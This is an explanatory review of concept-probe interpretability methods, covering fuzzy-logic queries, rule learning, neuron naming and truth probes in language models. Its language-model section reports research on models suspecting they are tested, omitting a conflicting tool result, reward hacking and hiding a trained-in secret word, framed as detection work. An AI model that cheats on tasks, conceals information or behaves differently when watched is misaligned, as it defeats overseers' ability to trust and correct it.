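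A guard needs a yes-or-no condition, so the tester has to choose a cut-off for each probe. Applying the cut-off to the whole condition instead can give strange results. Two probe values of 0.7 each pass a cut-off of 0.5, for example, but their product, 0.49, does not. The tester also needs to know how many images pass the guard, because LTNs give "for all" the value 1 when none do. A small number leaves a wide margin of error. If the network labels three out of three striped equids correctly, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for its true success rate runs from 44 to 100 per cent.

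When a query needs to be limited to a domain, Wagner adds the domain to the "if" part. This keeps images outside the domain from counting as failures, but it counts them as successes instead.

The third check is the converse, "zebra implies equid and stripe". A network that labelled every image "zebra" would satisfy the original rule perfectly, but the converse would reveal the problem. The contrapositive, "not zebra implies not both equid and stripe", would add nothing, because in product logic it always has the same value as the original rule.

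In an experiment on pictures of factories, Wagner tested rules that implied the concept "factory" and rules that followed from it. Probes for machines, concrete, boxes and factories took CLIP's activations as input, and each was trained on 100 positive images and 100 random negatives. Over 2,000 ImageNet images, "machine and concrete and box implies factory" had a value of 0.97. In the other direction, "factory implies machine" had a value of 0.92, "factory implies concrete" 0.86 and "factory implies box" 0.46.

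The low value is the most informative of these because a rule can fail only where its condition is true. At p = 2, a value of 0.46 means that the squared failures add up to 2,000 × 0.54², or about 583. Each image can contribute at most 1, so the factory probe must have responded to at least 583 images. The condition "factory" was therefore common, and if the queries used the same images, the 0.92 for machines can't be the result of a rarely met condition. This argument doesn't apply to the first rule, whose condition combines three concepts and may hardly ever have been met.

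The last check compares the rule with one in which the condition carries no information. The tester can shuffle the condition's truth values among the images, which keeps the number of positive cases the same, and recalculate the rule many times. In a more demanding version, the tester retrains the stripe probe on shuffled labels. The retrained probe may respond to more or fewer images than the real one, so the tester should adjust the retrained probe's cut-off until both respond to the same number.

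The next table shows the results of the checks for three networks, each tested on 1,000 images, including 50 of striped equids. All values use p = 2, and the last column shows the value expected after shuffling.

| Images labelled "zebra" | Rule over all images | Rule where its condition holds | Converse where its condition holds | Rule with shuffled condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0 | No such images | 0.78 |
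| The 50 striped equids | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| The 50 striped equids and 200 plain horses | 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.81 |

The shuffled value is the effective baseline for judging a formula. A score of 0.78 is no better than a meaningless condition would get on this set of images, even though it would pass if the tester counted any formula above 0.75 as true.

### Agreement between outputs

A rule that passes all four checks shows only that the outputs agree, not that the network labels an animal a zebra because it has stripes. In the toy network, "zebra implies stripe" was true of all four images, although the zebra score depended only on grass.

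This can happen because a formula's value depends only on the numbers that the probes and the network produce for each image. Logical implication has no causal direction, so the rule and its contrapositive are interchangeable.

A probe is a side branch that the tester attaches to the network, and its output never reaches the zebra class. The probe and the zebra class both depend on the same activations, so they may agree because they respond to the same animals, without either affecting the other.

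Equid, stripe and zebra all scored high for the photograph of a quagga. These scores fit the explanation that the network combined a horse-like shape with stripes, but they fit equally well if it recognised the upright mane without using the coat. Editing the photograph to remove the stripes would help to decide between these explanations.

Choosing images carefully can make agreement more informative. Wagner repeated a well-known experiment in which a classifier learns to tell wolves from huskies using photographs where only the wolves stand in snow. Wagner trained the classifier on 80 photographs and the snow probe on 25 images, then queried the classifier on 1,000 ImageNet images of huskies and other dogs. "Wolf implies snow" and the query linking snow to the wolf label both had high values.

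On photographs of real wolves, the first rule could be true simply because wolves often live in snowy places. If the test images contain only dogs, every "wolf" label is a mistake, and snow becomes a much better explanation. Something else that comes with snow, such as a bright background, could still be responsible. Wagner had built the shortcut into the training data, so there was good reason to believe the answer before running the query.

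### How the choice of operators changes the answer

Product logic is one of several systems that agree with ordinary logic when all values are 0 or 1 but differ from one another for values in between. The table compares five combinations, first with equid at 0.9, stripe at 0.8 and two different zebra outputs, and then for an image where all three values are 0.5.

| "And" | "A implies B" | Zebra 0.95 | Zebra 0.3 | All three 0.5 |
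|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Reichenbach: 1 − a + ab | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Product | Goguen: 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b/a | 1 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Minimum | Kleene–Dienes: the larger of 1 − a and b | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Minimum | Gödel: 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b | 1 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Łukasiewicz: a + b − 1, or 0 if negative | Łukasiewicz: 1 − a + b, or 1 if larger | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |

The same probes and network can thus give a rule any value from 0.30 to 0.60 for one picture. A published truth value means little without the operators and the value of p, since these choices could change whether the rule passes a fixed cut-off such as 0.5.

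Most research on operators concerns training, where a network adjusts its weights to make formulas truer. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, found that many operators, including some of the best known, are highly unsuitable for this. The minimum, for example, passes a correction only to its smaller input. If equid is 0.9 and stripe is 0.8, a small change in equid has no effect on min(0.9, 0.8), so training can't adjust equid.

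When a rule fails, training can correct it by making the conclusion truer or the condition less true. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) measures these two corrections with derivatives and also finds a strong imbalance between them. In the Reichenbach implication, where a is the truth value of the condition and b is that of the conclusion, the derivative for making the conclusion truer is a, and the derivative for making the condition less true is 1 − b. For a teapot with a = 0.01 and b = 0.01, these are 0.01 and 0.99. Training therefore works almost entirely by making the condition less true, although the rule is already true.

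Van Krieken and colleagues introduced a new family of implications to reduce this imbalance. In their experiments, the largest improvements came from mixed sets of operators that no longer obey the usual laws of logic. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) favours the Reichenbach implication because its derivatives correspond to classical rules of inference. For "for all", it favours an operator that adds up the logarithms of the truth values.

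These recommendations don't settle which operators suit an audit, where nothing is being trained. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the truth values, so 1,000 images with a value of 0.99 each would give 0.00004. That may work as a training signal, but few readers would recognise it as describing a rule that almost holds everywhere. Łukasiewicz logic has the advantage that "striped or not striped" is always completely true, but an implication gets a value of 1 on any image where its conclusion is at least as true as its condition, including images where every probe is undecided.

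For an audit, a guarded rule at p = 1 is the easiest to interpret. With yes-or-no values, its truth value is the share of striped equids that the network labels "zebra". A tester can also report the value at p = 2 to show whether a few images fail badly, and repeat the query with another set of operators to check whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

### Checking perception networks

In some applications, the tester wants to establish that outputs agree, whatever the reason. For example, a network that detects pedestrians should report a person wherever it detects an arm. In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic and Concept Embeddings*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) checked trained object detectors with rules that relate visual concepts. Like CAVs, their concept embeddings come from examples and leave the network unchanged, so a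 rule can include concepts that the detector never learned to report.

Such a rule can also monitor the detector while it is in use. If an arm probe gives 0.9 at some point in the picture and the detector gives 0.1 for "person" there, the rule "arm implies person" has a value of 1 − 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.19. The system could respond to this low value by slowing the car down or storing the picture for inspection. The check doesn't require the picture to be labelled.

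Rare conditions are an even greater problem within a picture than across a dataset. If 50 of 10,000 small regions show an arm and the detector misses the person entirely, the rule still has an average value of 0.995 over the regions, or 0.93 at p = 2. A monitor should therefore evaluate the rule only where the arm probe responds, or use the rule's lowest value over all regions.

The rule will also miss some of the most dangerous errors. The probe and the detector read the same network, so a pedestrian in dark clothes may leave too little trace in the activations for either to respond. Both values are then close to 0, and the rule's truth value is close to 1. Such a rule can detect a contradiction between two parts of a network, but finding what both missed requires labelled images or a second sensor.

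## Learning rules and definitions from concept activations

A tester needs to have a rule in mind for a logical query to be useful. If the tester doesn't have a rule, a program can search for one that reproduces the network's outputs, using concepts that probes detect in the network's activations.

### Justifying an output with an ontology

An ontology is a set of concepts with logical statements about how they relate. *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, 2021) used one to justify the outputs of three image networks. Each network recognised one type of train (A, B or C) in simple drawings, with about 99 per cent accuracy. The ontology defined these types using more familiar concepts. For example, a train is type B if it is a passenger train or a long freight train.

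For each concept, they trained a probe on the frozen network's activations, which they call a mapping network. Some were single neurons, equivalent to a linear probe, and others had three small layers. A justification then takes three steps:

1. The mapping networks predict which concepts the image shows.
2. A program adds these predictions to the ontology as facts.
3. A reasoner finds the facts and statements that together imply the network's output, leaving out any that aren't needed.

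For one picture that the network labelled type B, the mapping networks predicted a long train and a freight train, but not a passenger train. The justification for the label combines the first two predictions with two statements from the ontology: a long train that is also a freight train is a long freight train, and every long freight train is type B.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tested 11 concepts on each network, using 800 labelled images to train each mapping network. The most accurate mapping networks were typically those for concepts relevant to the network's own train type. Wagons with open roofs, which were irrelevant to all three types, could not be read reliably from any network. This suggests that the mapping networks weren't computing every concept themselves. "Long train" was also irrelevant to type C, but it could be read from the type C network because most type C trains in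 the data happened to be long.

A few activations were often enough for an accurate mapping network. The network for "war train" was 97.2 per cent accurate with 10,480 activations and 99.3 per cent accurate with four. The researchers also covered parts of the images with a grey square to see what the mapping networks responded to. They could make sense of the result in 94 per cent of the images. For example, covering the only passenger wagon lowered the output for "passenger wagon".

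They then generated justifications for 1,000 images of each type. All of an image's justifications were correct for 85.5 per cent of type A images, 94.2 per cent of type B and 90.6 per cent of type C. "Correct" here means that the mapping networks were right about the concepts involved. It doesn't mean that the main network used those concepts, since the reasoner never examines how the network computes its output. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite accept this, describing the justifications as plausible accounts of how the network might have reached its answer and comparing them to the reasons people come up with when asked to explain a choice they have already made.

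### Learning the definitions

Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) next did without the ontology. In *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, they used the same train networks but had a program learn the definitions. Fulde (2023) describes the procedure in a review of the same title. The researchers kept only concepts whose mapping networks were at least 90 per cent accurate, then ran the main network and the mapping networks on 3,000 images. The program, DL-Learner, searched for a short logical definition that was true of the images the main network had given a particular label, such as type A, and false of the rest.

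They measured the learned definition's fidelity, which is the share of test images on which the definition, applied to the mapping networks' predictions, gives the same answer as the main network. The table shows average fidelities from the slides *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks* by Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues.

| Concepts available to the program | Type A | Type B | Type C |
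|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven concepts describing trains and wagons | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Concepts describing wagons only | 94.6% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| One set of five concepts | 50.2% | 92.5% | 76.8% |

With 11 concepts available, the program usually defined type A as "war train or empty train" and type C as "mixed train or rural train", as the ontology does. It defined type B as "long freight train, or passenger train that is not an empty train". The last condition is odd, because a passenger train has circles drawn in at least one wagon, so it can't be empty. The program may have added the condition to correct the mapping network's mistakes on passenger trains. If so, the condition describes a probe's errors rather than the network being probed.

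The last row shows the results when the right concepts are missing. For type A, the best rule the program could learn was "every train", which agreed with the network about half the time. A tester can at least tell from such a low fidelity that something is wrong. For type B, however, the program learned "at least three wagons, or a long freight train" and still reached a fidelity of 92.5 per cent. Having three wagons doesn't make a train type B, but in these images it was a good substitute for the missing concept "passenger train". Over 20 random sets of five concepts, fidelity averaged 72.6 per cent.

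### Naming individual neurons

A tester can also start with a neuron and ask what it responds to. There may be no simple answer, because hidden neurons don't necessarily match features a person would recognise (*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, 2020).

Network dissection (Bau et al., 2017) matches each unit to the single concept in the Broden dataset whose labeled regions best overlap the areas where the unit is active. The unit counts as a detector for that concept if the overlap divided by the combined area exceeds 0.04, a low threshold.

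Mu and Andreas extended this in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) by combining concepts with "and", "or" and "not". Suppose a unit is active over 100 regions. "Water" covers 80 regions, 40 of which are active, so its score is 40 ÷ (100 + 80 − 40) = 0.29. "Water or river" covers 120 regions, 70 of which are active, and scores 70 ÷ 150 = 0.47. If 30 of those 120 regions are blue, all of them inactive, "(water or river) and not blue" covers the other 90 and scores 70 ÷ 120 = 0.58.

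The number of possible formulas grows too quickly with length to try them all. With 1,000 concepts and three ways to combine two of them, there are about three million formulas of length two and nine billion of length three. Mu and Andreas therefore keep only the best few formulas at each length and extend those. With so many candidates, some will match a unit by chance, so a long formula needs testing on images not used in the search.

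### Concept induction

Concept induction uses a logical reasoner to propose a name. *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies* (2017) sketched how background knowledge could explain a network's classifications, and left hidden neurons for future work. *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026) applied concept induction to the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as "bathroom" and "street".

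For each neuron, they collected two groups of images, one that activated it to at least 80 per cent of its maximum and another that activated it to at most 20 per cent. People had already listed the objects in each image, and a program matched these objects to a hierarchy of about two million classes drawn from Wikipedia. The reasoner then looked for a class, or a combination of classes, that fitted the first group and not the second. It ranked candidates by coverage:

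(strongly activating images that fit + weakly activating images that don't) ÷ all the images.

Suppose 20 images strongly activate a neuron and 980 barely do. If a crosswalk appears in 18 of the first group and 10 of the second, the coverage of "crosswalk" is (18 + 970) ÷ 1,000 = 0.988. But coverage, like probe accuracy, can be misleadingly high when the groups are very unequal in size. Here, a name that fitted none of the images would still score 0.98. In the experiment, the best name for every neuron had a coverage above 0.96. "Paper towels and jar" reached 0.999, yet none of the new pictures of those objects activated the neuron.

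Dalal and colleagues tested each proposed name on new pictures found by searching Google Images for it. They counted the name as confirmed if at least 80 per cent of the pictures activated the neuron at all. One neuron's proposed name was "crosswalk", and 165 of 186 crosswalk pictures (88.7 per cent) activated it, compared with 28.9 per cent of pictures found with the other names. They then used the remaining pictures to test whether each neuron with a confirmed name responded significantly more strongly to its own concept than to others.

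They repeated the procedure with names from two other sources. CLIP-Dissect chooses names from 20,000 common English words using CLIP, the network trained on captioned images. GPT-4, a language model, received lists of the objects in the two groups of images and proposed what distinguished the groups. The table also gives the average accuracy of linear probes trained on the whole layer to detect the proposed concepts, confirmed or not.

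| Source of names | Neurons with a confirmed name | Distinct confirmed names | Passed the second test | Average probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 19 of 20 | 91.5% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 | 8 of 8 | 91.6% |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 14 | 25 of 27 | 87.6% |

Dalal and colleagues conclude that concept induction did best because it produced the most distinct names and its concepts were easy to detect in the layer. GPT-4 named more neurons, but often with one of the network's own classes, such as "bathroom" or "kitchen". Such names reveal little about neurons so close to the output. Concept induction gave more specific names, such as "shower stall and cistern", but these could be misleading if the neuron responds to bathrooms in general. Testing the neuron on pictures of bathrooms without showers would help to determine which it responds to.

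A separate study compared explanations of how two sets of scene photographs differed. Participants chose GPT-4's list of concepts over the one from concept induction 63 per cent of the time. They chose lists written by people over GPT-4's 69 per cent of the time, and over concept induction's 83 per cent of the time. The study measured how well the lists described the photographs, so it doesn't show which method describes neurons better.

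### What a confirmed name means

The 80 per cent rule does not account for how often a neuron responds to other things. One neuron had the confirmed name "central reservation", the strip that divides a major road. It responded to 95.5 per cent of pictures of central reservations but also to 85 per cent of the other pictures. Two other names for the same neuron also passed the test: "highways" from CLIP-Dissect and "outdoor urban scene" from GPT-4. None of the three names describes everything that activates the neuron, which also responded to 99 per cent of mountain pictures.

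Dalal and colleagues address this by reporting an error margin, which is the share of pictures without the concept that activate the neuron beyond a given level. For "buffet", 12.4 per cent of pictures without a buffet activated the neuron to more than a fifth of its maximum. They take this to mean that at most about 12.4 per cent of buffet detections would be wrong, but the share of wrong detections also depends on how common buffets are. In 1,000 pictures that included ten buffets, the neuron would respond to about 123 of the other 990. Even if it responded to all ten buffets, about 92 per cent of its detections would be wrong.

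Combining neurons made the names more reliable. One neuron named "skyscraper" was active for 99 per cent of skyscraper pictures and 55 per cent of the others. Four such neurons were active together for 81 per cent of skyscraper pictures and 13 per cent of the others. This fits the idea behind CAVs that a concept may be easier to read from many neurons than from one.

### Rules over parts and filters

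Inductive logic programming uses background facts to search for rules that cover the positive examples and exclude the negative ones. Its rules can include relations between objects, which a single CAV can't express. In *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (2020), Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid applied it to networks that distinguish normal faces from faces with the features in the wrong places. Probes on the activations located the eyes, nose and mouth in each picture, and a separate program computed which was above which. The learned rules described a face through relations such as a nose being above a mouth, and they closely matched the networks' classifications. However, the relation "above" came from the researchers' program, so the match doesn't show that the networks represent it.

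*NeSyFOLD*, by Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2023), learns rules directly from a convolutional network's filters, each of which looks for one pattern across the image. It works in four steps:

1. For each image, a program measures how strongly each filter in the last convolutional layer responds.
2. It turns each measurement into "on" or "off" using a threshold for that filter.
3. A rule learner finds rules, with exceptions, that predict the network's answer. One might be "kitchen if filter 12 is on, unless filter 40 is on".
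4. Another program names the filters by comparing the places where they respond with labelled outlines, much as network dissection does.

The rules then replace all the later layers, so they describe exactly how the combined model assigns a class based on its filters. However, this model's predictions can differ from the original network's.

Rule sets can become too long to read even when the computation is simple. Suppose a class score adds up ten filters with equal weights and is positive if at least five are on. Writing this as ordinary "if" rules takes 252 rules, one for every group of five filters. Padalkar and colleagues found that training the network to rely on fewer filters made the rule sets much smaller without reducing their accuracy or fidelity. But this changes the network, so it doesn't help with auditing one that is already trained.

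A more compact notation also helps. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* uses rules of the form "at least five of these ten", which express the same computation in one line. It found rules that were both short and accurate for the final layer, but often found none for the internal layers. A tester should report a rule's length along with its fidelity, because a rule with hundreds of conditions may match the network closely and still explain very little.

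### A matching rule can describe a different computation

High fidelity doesn't show that a network follows the learned rule. On the toy network's original four images, a program with probes for "equid" and "stripes" could learn "zebra if equid and striped" with 100 per cent fidelity, although the zebra score depended only on grass. It would need a probe for grass to learn the true rule, "zebra if on grass", which is shorter and equally faithful.

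Adding the plain horse on grassland lowers the fidelity of the stripes rule to 80 per cent but leaves that of the grass rule at 100 per cent. Fidelity is therefore most informative on images where competing rules give different answers, and ordinary test images may include few of these.

This problem is worse for accurate networks. If a network is right about 990 of 1,000 images, the true definition of the class, applied to perfect concept labels, agrees with the network on all but its ten mistakes. Its fidelity is 99 per cent however the network works. A tester can check for this by calculating fidelity separately on the network's mistakes, but an accurate network makes so few that the test set must be large. The high fidelities for the train networks show that the learned definitions fit the task, but they are much weaker evidence about how the networks solve it.

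Ferreira and colleagues ran a test that addresses this objection more directly. They modified the dataset so that either of two pairs of features, called "top" and "bottom", was enough to define the class, and trained 50 networks on it. The program always produced the "bottom" definition when it learned from the dataset's own concept labels. When it learned from the mapping networks, it produced the "top" definition for some networks, the "bottom" one for others and other combinations for the rest, with each of these three outcomes accounting for 22 to 42 per cent of the networks. The mapping networks therefore provided information that the labels alone couldn't.

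Most likely, each network made some features easier to read than others, and the program favoured those. This supports the researchers' claim that the definitions reflect what a network represents. But a network can encode a feature it doesn't use, so the next step would be to change the top features in an image, leave the bottom ones alone, and see whether the output changes. Mu and Andreas did something similar when they used their formulas to choose objects to paste into photographs, which changed the network's answers in predictable ways.

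The choice of vocabulary is harder to test. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, an earlier version of their work, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) argued that lists of concepts chosen by people rest on the unfounded assumption that these concepts are suitable for explaining a network. Their hierarchy of two million classes is meant to reduce reliance on this assumption.

In practice, the reasoner has fewer than two million classes to choose from. An image connects to the hierarchy only through the objects that people have labelled in it, so the reasoner can use only those objects and the broader classes they belong to. If a neuron responds to dim light or a low camera angle, the reasoner will name the neuron after whichever object tends to appear in such pictures. New pictures of that object may well share that light or angle, in which case the wrong name would pass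 the test.

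## Probing language models for concepts and inferences

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes a separate list of activations for each token, so a tester probing a 32-layer model on a ten-token sentence has 320 lists to choose from.

Most studies of truth use the activations for the last token. In a model that generates text, a token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. In "The city of Paris is in France.", the activations for the full stop can reflect whether the sentence is true, but those for "Paris" can't, because "France" comes later. BERT, by contrast, uses the words on both sides of each token.

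In a long response, the signal may appear at only a few tokens. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They examined 50 random tokens per response. In one scenario, the model wrote openly about its suspicion more often than their method detected it, apparently because these remarks took up a small part of responses thousands of tokens long. If a signal appears at 1 per cent of tokens, 50 random tokens will miss it 61 per cent of the time. But the method detected no suspicion even at the tokens next to the remarks, so sampling was not the whole problem.

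Reading every token, by contrast, leads to more false alarms. A probe that wrongly flags one token in 1,000 would raise about three false alarms in a response of 3,000 tokens.

### Concepts without clear examples

People can sort photographs into striped and plain ones at a glance. Testing a probe for truth is harder, because the labels describe the world and the model may be mistaken about it. If a model has learned the wrong country for a town, a probe could read its activations correctly and still be marked wrong. Testers can reduce this risk by using facts that the model almost certainly knows, but this tests the probe only on easy facts.

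Intent is even harder to label. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. One labeller might call this response deceptive, because it hid the tool's result, and another might call it correct. A probe trained on such cases learns whatever rule the labellers followed.

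Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) studies a similar concept, reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire, an interpretability company, found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes to detect it in real time. This signal is enough to flag cheating, but the title's claim that models "know" they are cheating is stronger. The best negative examples for such a probe are honest attempts at the same tasks, because a probe trained with ordinary conversations as negatives could learn to detect tasks that have a loophole instead of cheating.

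### When the text gives the answer away

Text examples can also contain the concept's name. If every positive example of "the user is a doctor" contains the word "doctor", a probe can succeed just by detecting that word.

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained models to hide a secret word, which kept the word out of most of the text. They made 20 versions of Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, with four versions for each of five words such as "leaf" and "moon". Half of the versions gave hints without naming the word, and half refused to help. Linear probes identified the word almost perfectly, even while a model was answering an unrelated request.

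However, examples from the same versions appeared in both the training and test sets. Training may leave a recognisable trace in each version's activations, so a probe could identify the version and memorise which word goes with it. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this possibility. Training the probe on three of the "leaf" versions and testing it on the fourth would help rule it out.

They also used a method without a trained probe, subtracting the original model's average activations from those of the trained version, much as a difference-of-means CAV does. They then passed the result through the model's output layer, which turns activations into a score for each word. The secret word ranked high when the more cooperative versions gave hints. Some results for refusals and unrelated requests, especially from the stricter versions, were close to those for shuffled labels. The near-perfect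 probes may therefore have worked partly by identifying the version.

### Whether a truth probe carries over

A truth probe is most useful on statements unlike its training examples, because nobody has labelled those. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured how well such probes generalize. They trained a linear probe for each of nine tasks at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Each task had between 1,000 and 2,000 statements, half of them true. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

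They evaluated the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one has 0.

Probes trained on simple statements about cities were almost perfect from layer 4 onward. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. This could happen if the probes detected whether the city and the country belong together.

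| Statement | City and country belong together | True |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in Australia | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in France | Yes | No |

A probe for this feature would classify every simple statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. In the middle layers, however, the probes generalized to negated statements.

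Poulis and colleagues tracked this change by measuring two directions. One separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not", and the other reverses its meaning for statements that contain "not". At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38 per cent of the variance related to truth and the general one for about 10 per cent. At layer 12 they accounted for about 33 per cent each, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more. An earlier study had examined only layer 12 and concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional space. Poulis and colleagues think that study examined the model midway through the change.

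*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. It tests this on Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using one layer from each. The layer-by-layer results suggest that the choice of layer could matter as much as the model or the type of probe.

Instructions also changed the direction. Poulis and colleagues placed the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and trained new probes. For simple facts, the new directions were nearly perpendicular to the old ones at some layers. A version of the new prompt ending in a full stop instead of a colon gave consistent results, so the change in punctuation alone didn't explain the difference.

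The question also helped some probes generalize. Without it, a probe trained on sums with two operations, such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48, generalized only weakly to facts about cities. Its average AUROC on those facts rose to 0.96 with instructions of this kind.

The probes generalized poorly to harder tasks. A probe trained on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82, so the activations did contain some information about the answer, but in a different direction. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

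Another possible explanation for the arithmetic result is that the model had not computed the answer by the last token. With the question in front, even a probe trained on three-operation sums scored only 0.59 on new ones. Poulis and colleagues didn't test whether the models could answer the questions. Such a test would help to distinguish a probe that fails to generalize from a model that can't find the answer. The harder statements were also longer.

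The model's knowledge may matter in other subjects as well. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that a nonlinear probe on the same Llama model has an AUROC of 0.84 for anatomy but 0.61 for abstract algebra. The listed evaluation accuracy is also much lower for abstract algebra (34 per cent, against 68 for anatomy). The paper attributes the fragility of truth probes to their reliance on superficial resemblance.

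Training on more varied data helps. Poulis and colleagues cite a study in which probes trained on a single task did not carry over to other tasks, but training on more than 40 datasets improved the results. Even so, a truth probe needs testing on the kind of text it will be used on, including negated and harder statements.

### How a Logic Tensor Probe works

A truth probe classifies whole statements. In *Probing LLMs for logical reasoning*, Manigrasso, Schouten and colleagues (2024) investigated whether a language model also draws conclusions from them, such as that Gordon is a carnivore because he is a German Shepherd. Their Logic Tensor Probe is a Logic Tensor Network that takes a frozen language model's activations as input. They trained separate probes on the layers of BERT-large (24 layers, 1,024 activations per token) and OpenLLaMA-7b (32 layers, 4,096 activations per token).

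The probe first finds the subject, action and object of the sentence. It learns one query vector for each, and converts each token's activations into a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of a query and a key, divided by a constant, measures how well they match. A softmax turns these scores into weights, and the probe takes the weighted sum of the values. Suppose the subject query's scores for the words of "Gordon is a carnivore" are 3, 0, 0 and 1. The weights are then about 0.81, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.11, so the sum comes mostly from the value for "Gordon".

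Small neural networks then act as predicates, assigning truth values to claims about these parts, for example that the subject is called Gordon, that the object is a German Shepherd, or that the object is a carnivore. Training adjusts the predicates and the attention to give the correct claims the highest possible truth values.

The training data contained 6,014 short statements from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The statements covered 271 named animals, 753 classes of animal, 8 broader groups and 28 habitats. Half were correct, such as "German Shepherd is a Carnivore", and half had the subject and object swapped, such as "German Shepherd is a Gordon".

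Manigrasso and colleagues then tested compound formulas that the probe was not trained to satisfy. One formula joins a name, an action, a class and a broader group with "and". They reasoned that if the probe satisfies such a formula anyway, it must be using information implicit in the language model's activations.

The table gives the satisfaction levels at the best layer, which was layer 8 for BERT and layer 24 for OpenLLaMA. The last column gives OpenLLaMA's results after training with shuffled labels.

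| Formula | BERT | OpenLLaMA | OpenLLaMA, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Broader group | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Habitat | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| Name, action and class | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Name, action, class and broader group | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Name, action, class and habitat | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.00 |

### The animal sentences contain the conclusion

For the formula with the broader group, Manigrasso and colleagues gave the language model a sentence of the form "Gordon is a German Shepherd and Gordon is Carnivorous", which already states the conclusion that the probe is supposed to infer. The result of 0.74, compared with 0.00 for shuffled labels, is therefore weaker evidence of inference than it seems.

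The formula also specifies the word to probe by applying the broader-group predicate to the object of the second half of the sentence, "Carnivorous". The same predicate had learned to recognise the group from the object during training, on statements such as "German Shepherd is a Carnivore". A probe can therefore satisfy the formula by recognising words, even if the language model draws no inference.

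The shuffled baseline can't rule this out, because it would be 0.00 even if the probe identified the broader group perfectly. A conjunction is close to 0 if any part of it is, and a guess among 753 classes is right about once in 753 tries. In OpenLLaMA, adding the group to the formula left the value at 0.74, which suggests that the score mostly reflects how well the probe tells the classes apart.

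When discussing their results, Manigrasso and colleagues describe a stricter test, in which the probe has to find the broader class from only the sentence "Gordon is a German Shepherd". That test would be informative, but it doesn't match the test sentences they list for the compound formulas.

They had also predicted that deduction would make different statements easiest to read at different layers, but in the WordNet results every formula has the same best layer within each model. In a footnote, they accept that a successful probe doesn't always prove the reasoning it describes, and that a model may recall a stored association instead of reasoning. With these sentences, the model doesn't even need to recall anything.

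### Implied frames

The second experiment used FrameNet, a collection of sentences annotated with the kinds of situation they describe, called frames. For example, "John lives in Amsterdam" expresses the frame "residence". Some frames imply others, so a sentence about a hostile encounter implies the frame "emotions" even if it doesn't mention emotions.

Manigrasso and colleagues trained probes to detect explicit and implied frames, then evaluated the rule "explicit frame implies implied frame". In OpenLLaMA, the rule had a value of 0.96, compared to 0.89 with shuffled labels and 0.94 with random features.

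These baselines are high because of the formula for implication, 1 − a + ab. A probe that always outputs 0.5 gets 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. A probe that has learned only how common the frames are might give every explicit frame 0.1 and every implied frame 0.4, whatever the sentence, and it would get 1 − 0.1 + 0.04 = 0.94. The real probe's 0.96 is therefore only slightly better than the score of a probe that ignores the sentence.

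The F1 scores are better evidence that the frames are readable. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of actual cases detected, so a probe gets no credit for correctly reporting that a frame is absent. In OpenLLaMA, F1 was 0.73 for explicit frames and 0.80 for implied ones, compared with 0.03 and 0.34 with random features.

Explicit and implied frames were both easiest to read at layer 8, in BERT and in OpenLLaMA. Manigrasso and colleagues take this as a sign that the models don't deduce implied frames from explicit ones, because deduction would make the implied frames easiest to read at a later layer. They deserve credit for reporting a result against the hypothesis their tool was meant to test, but the evidence is weak either way.

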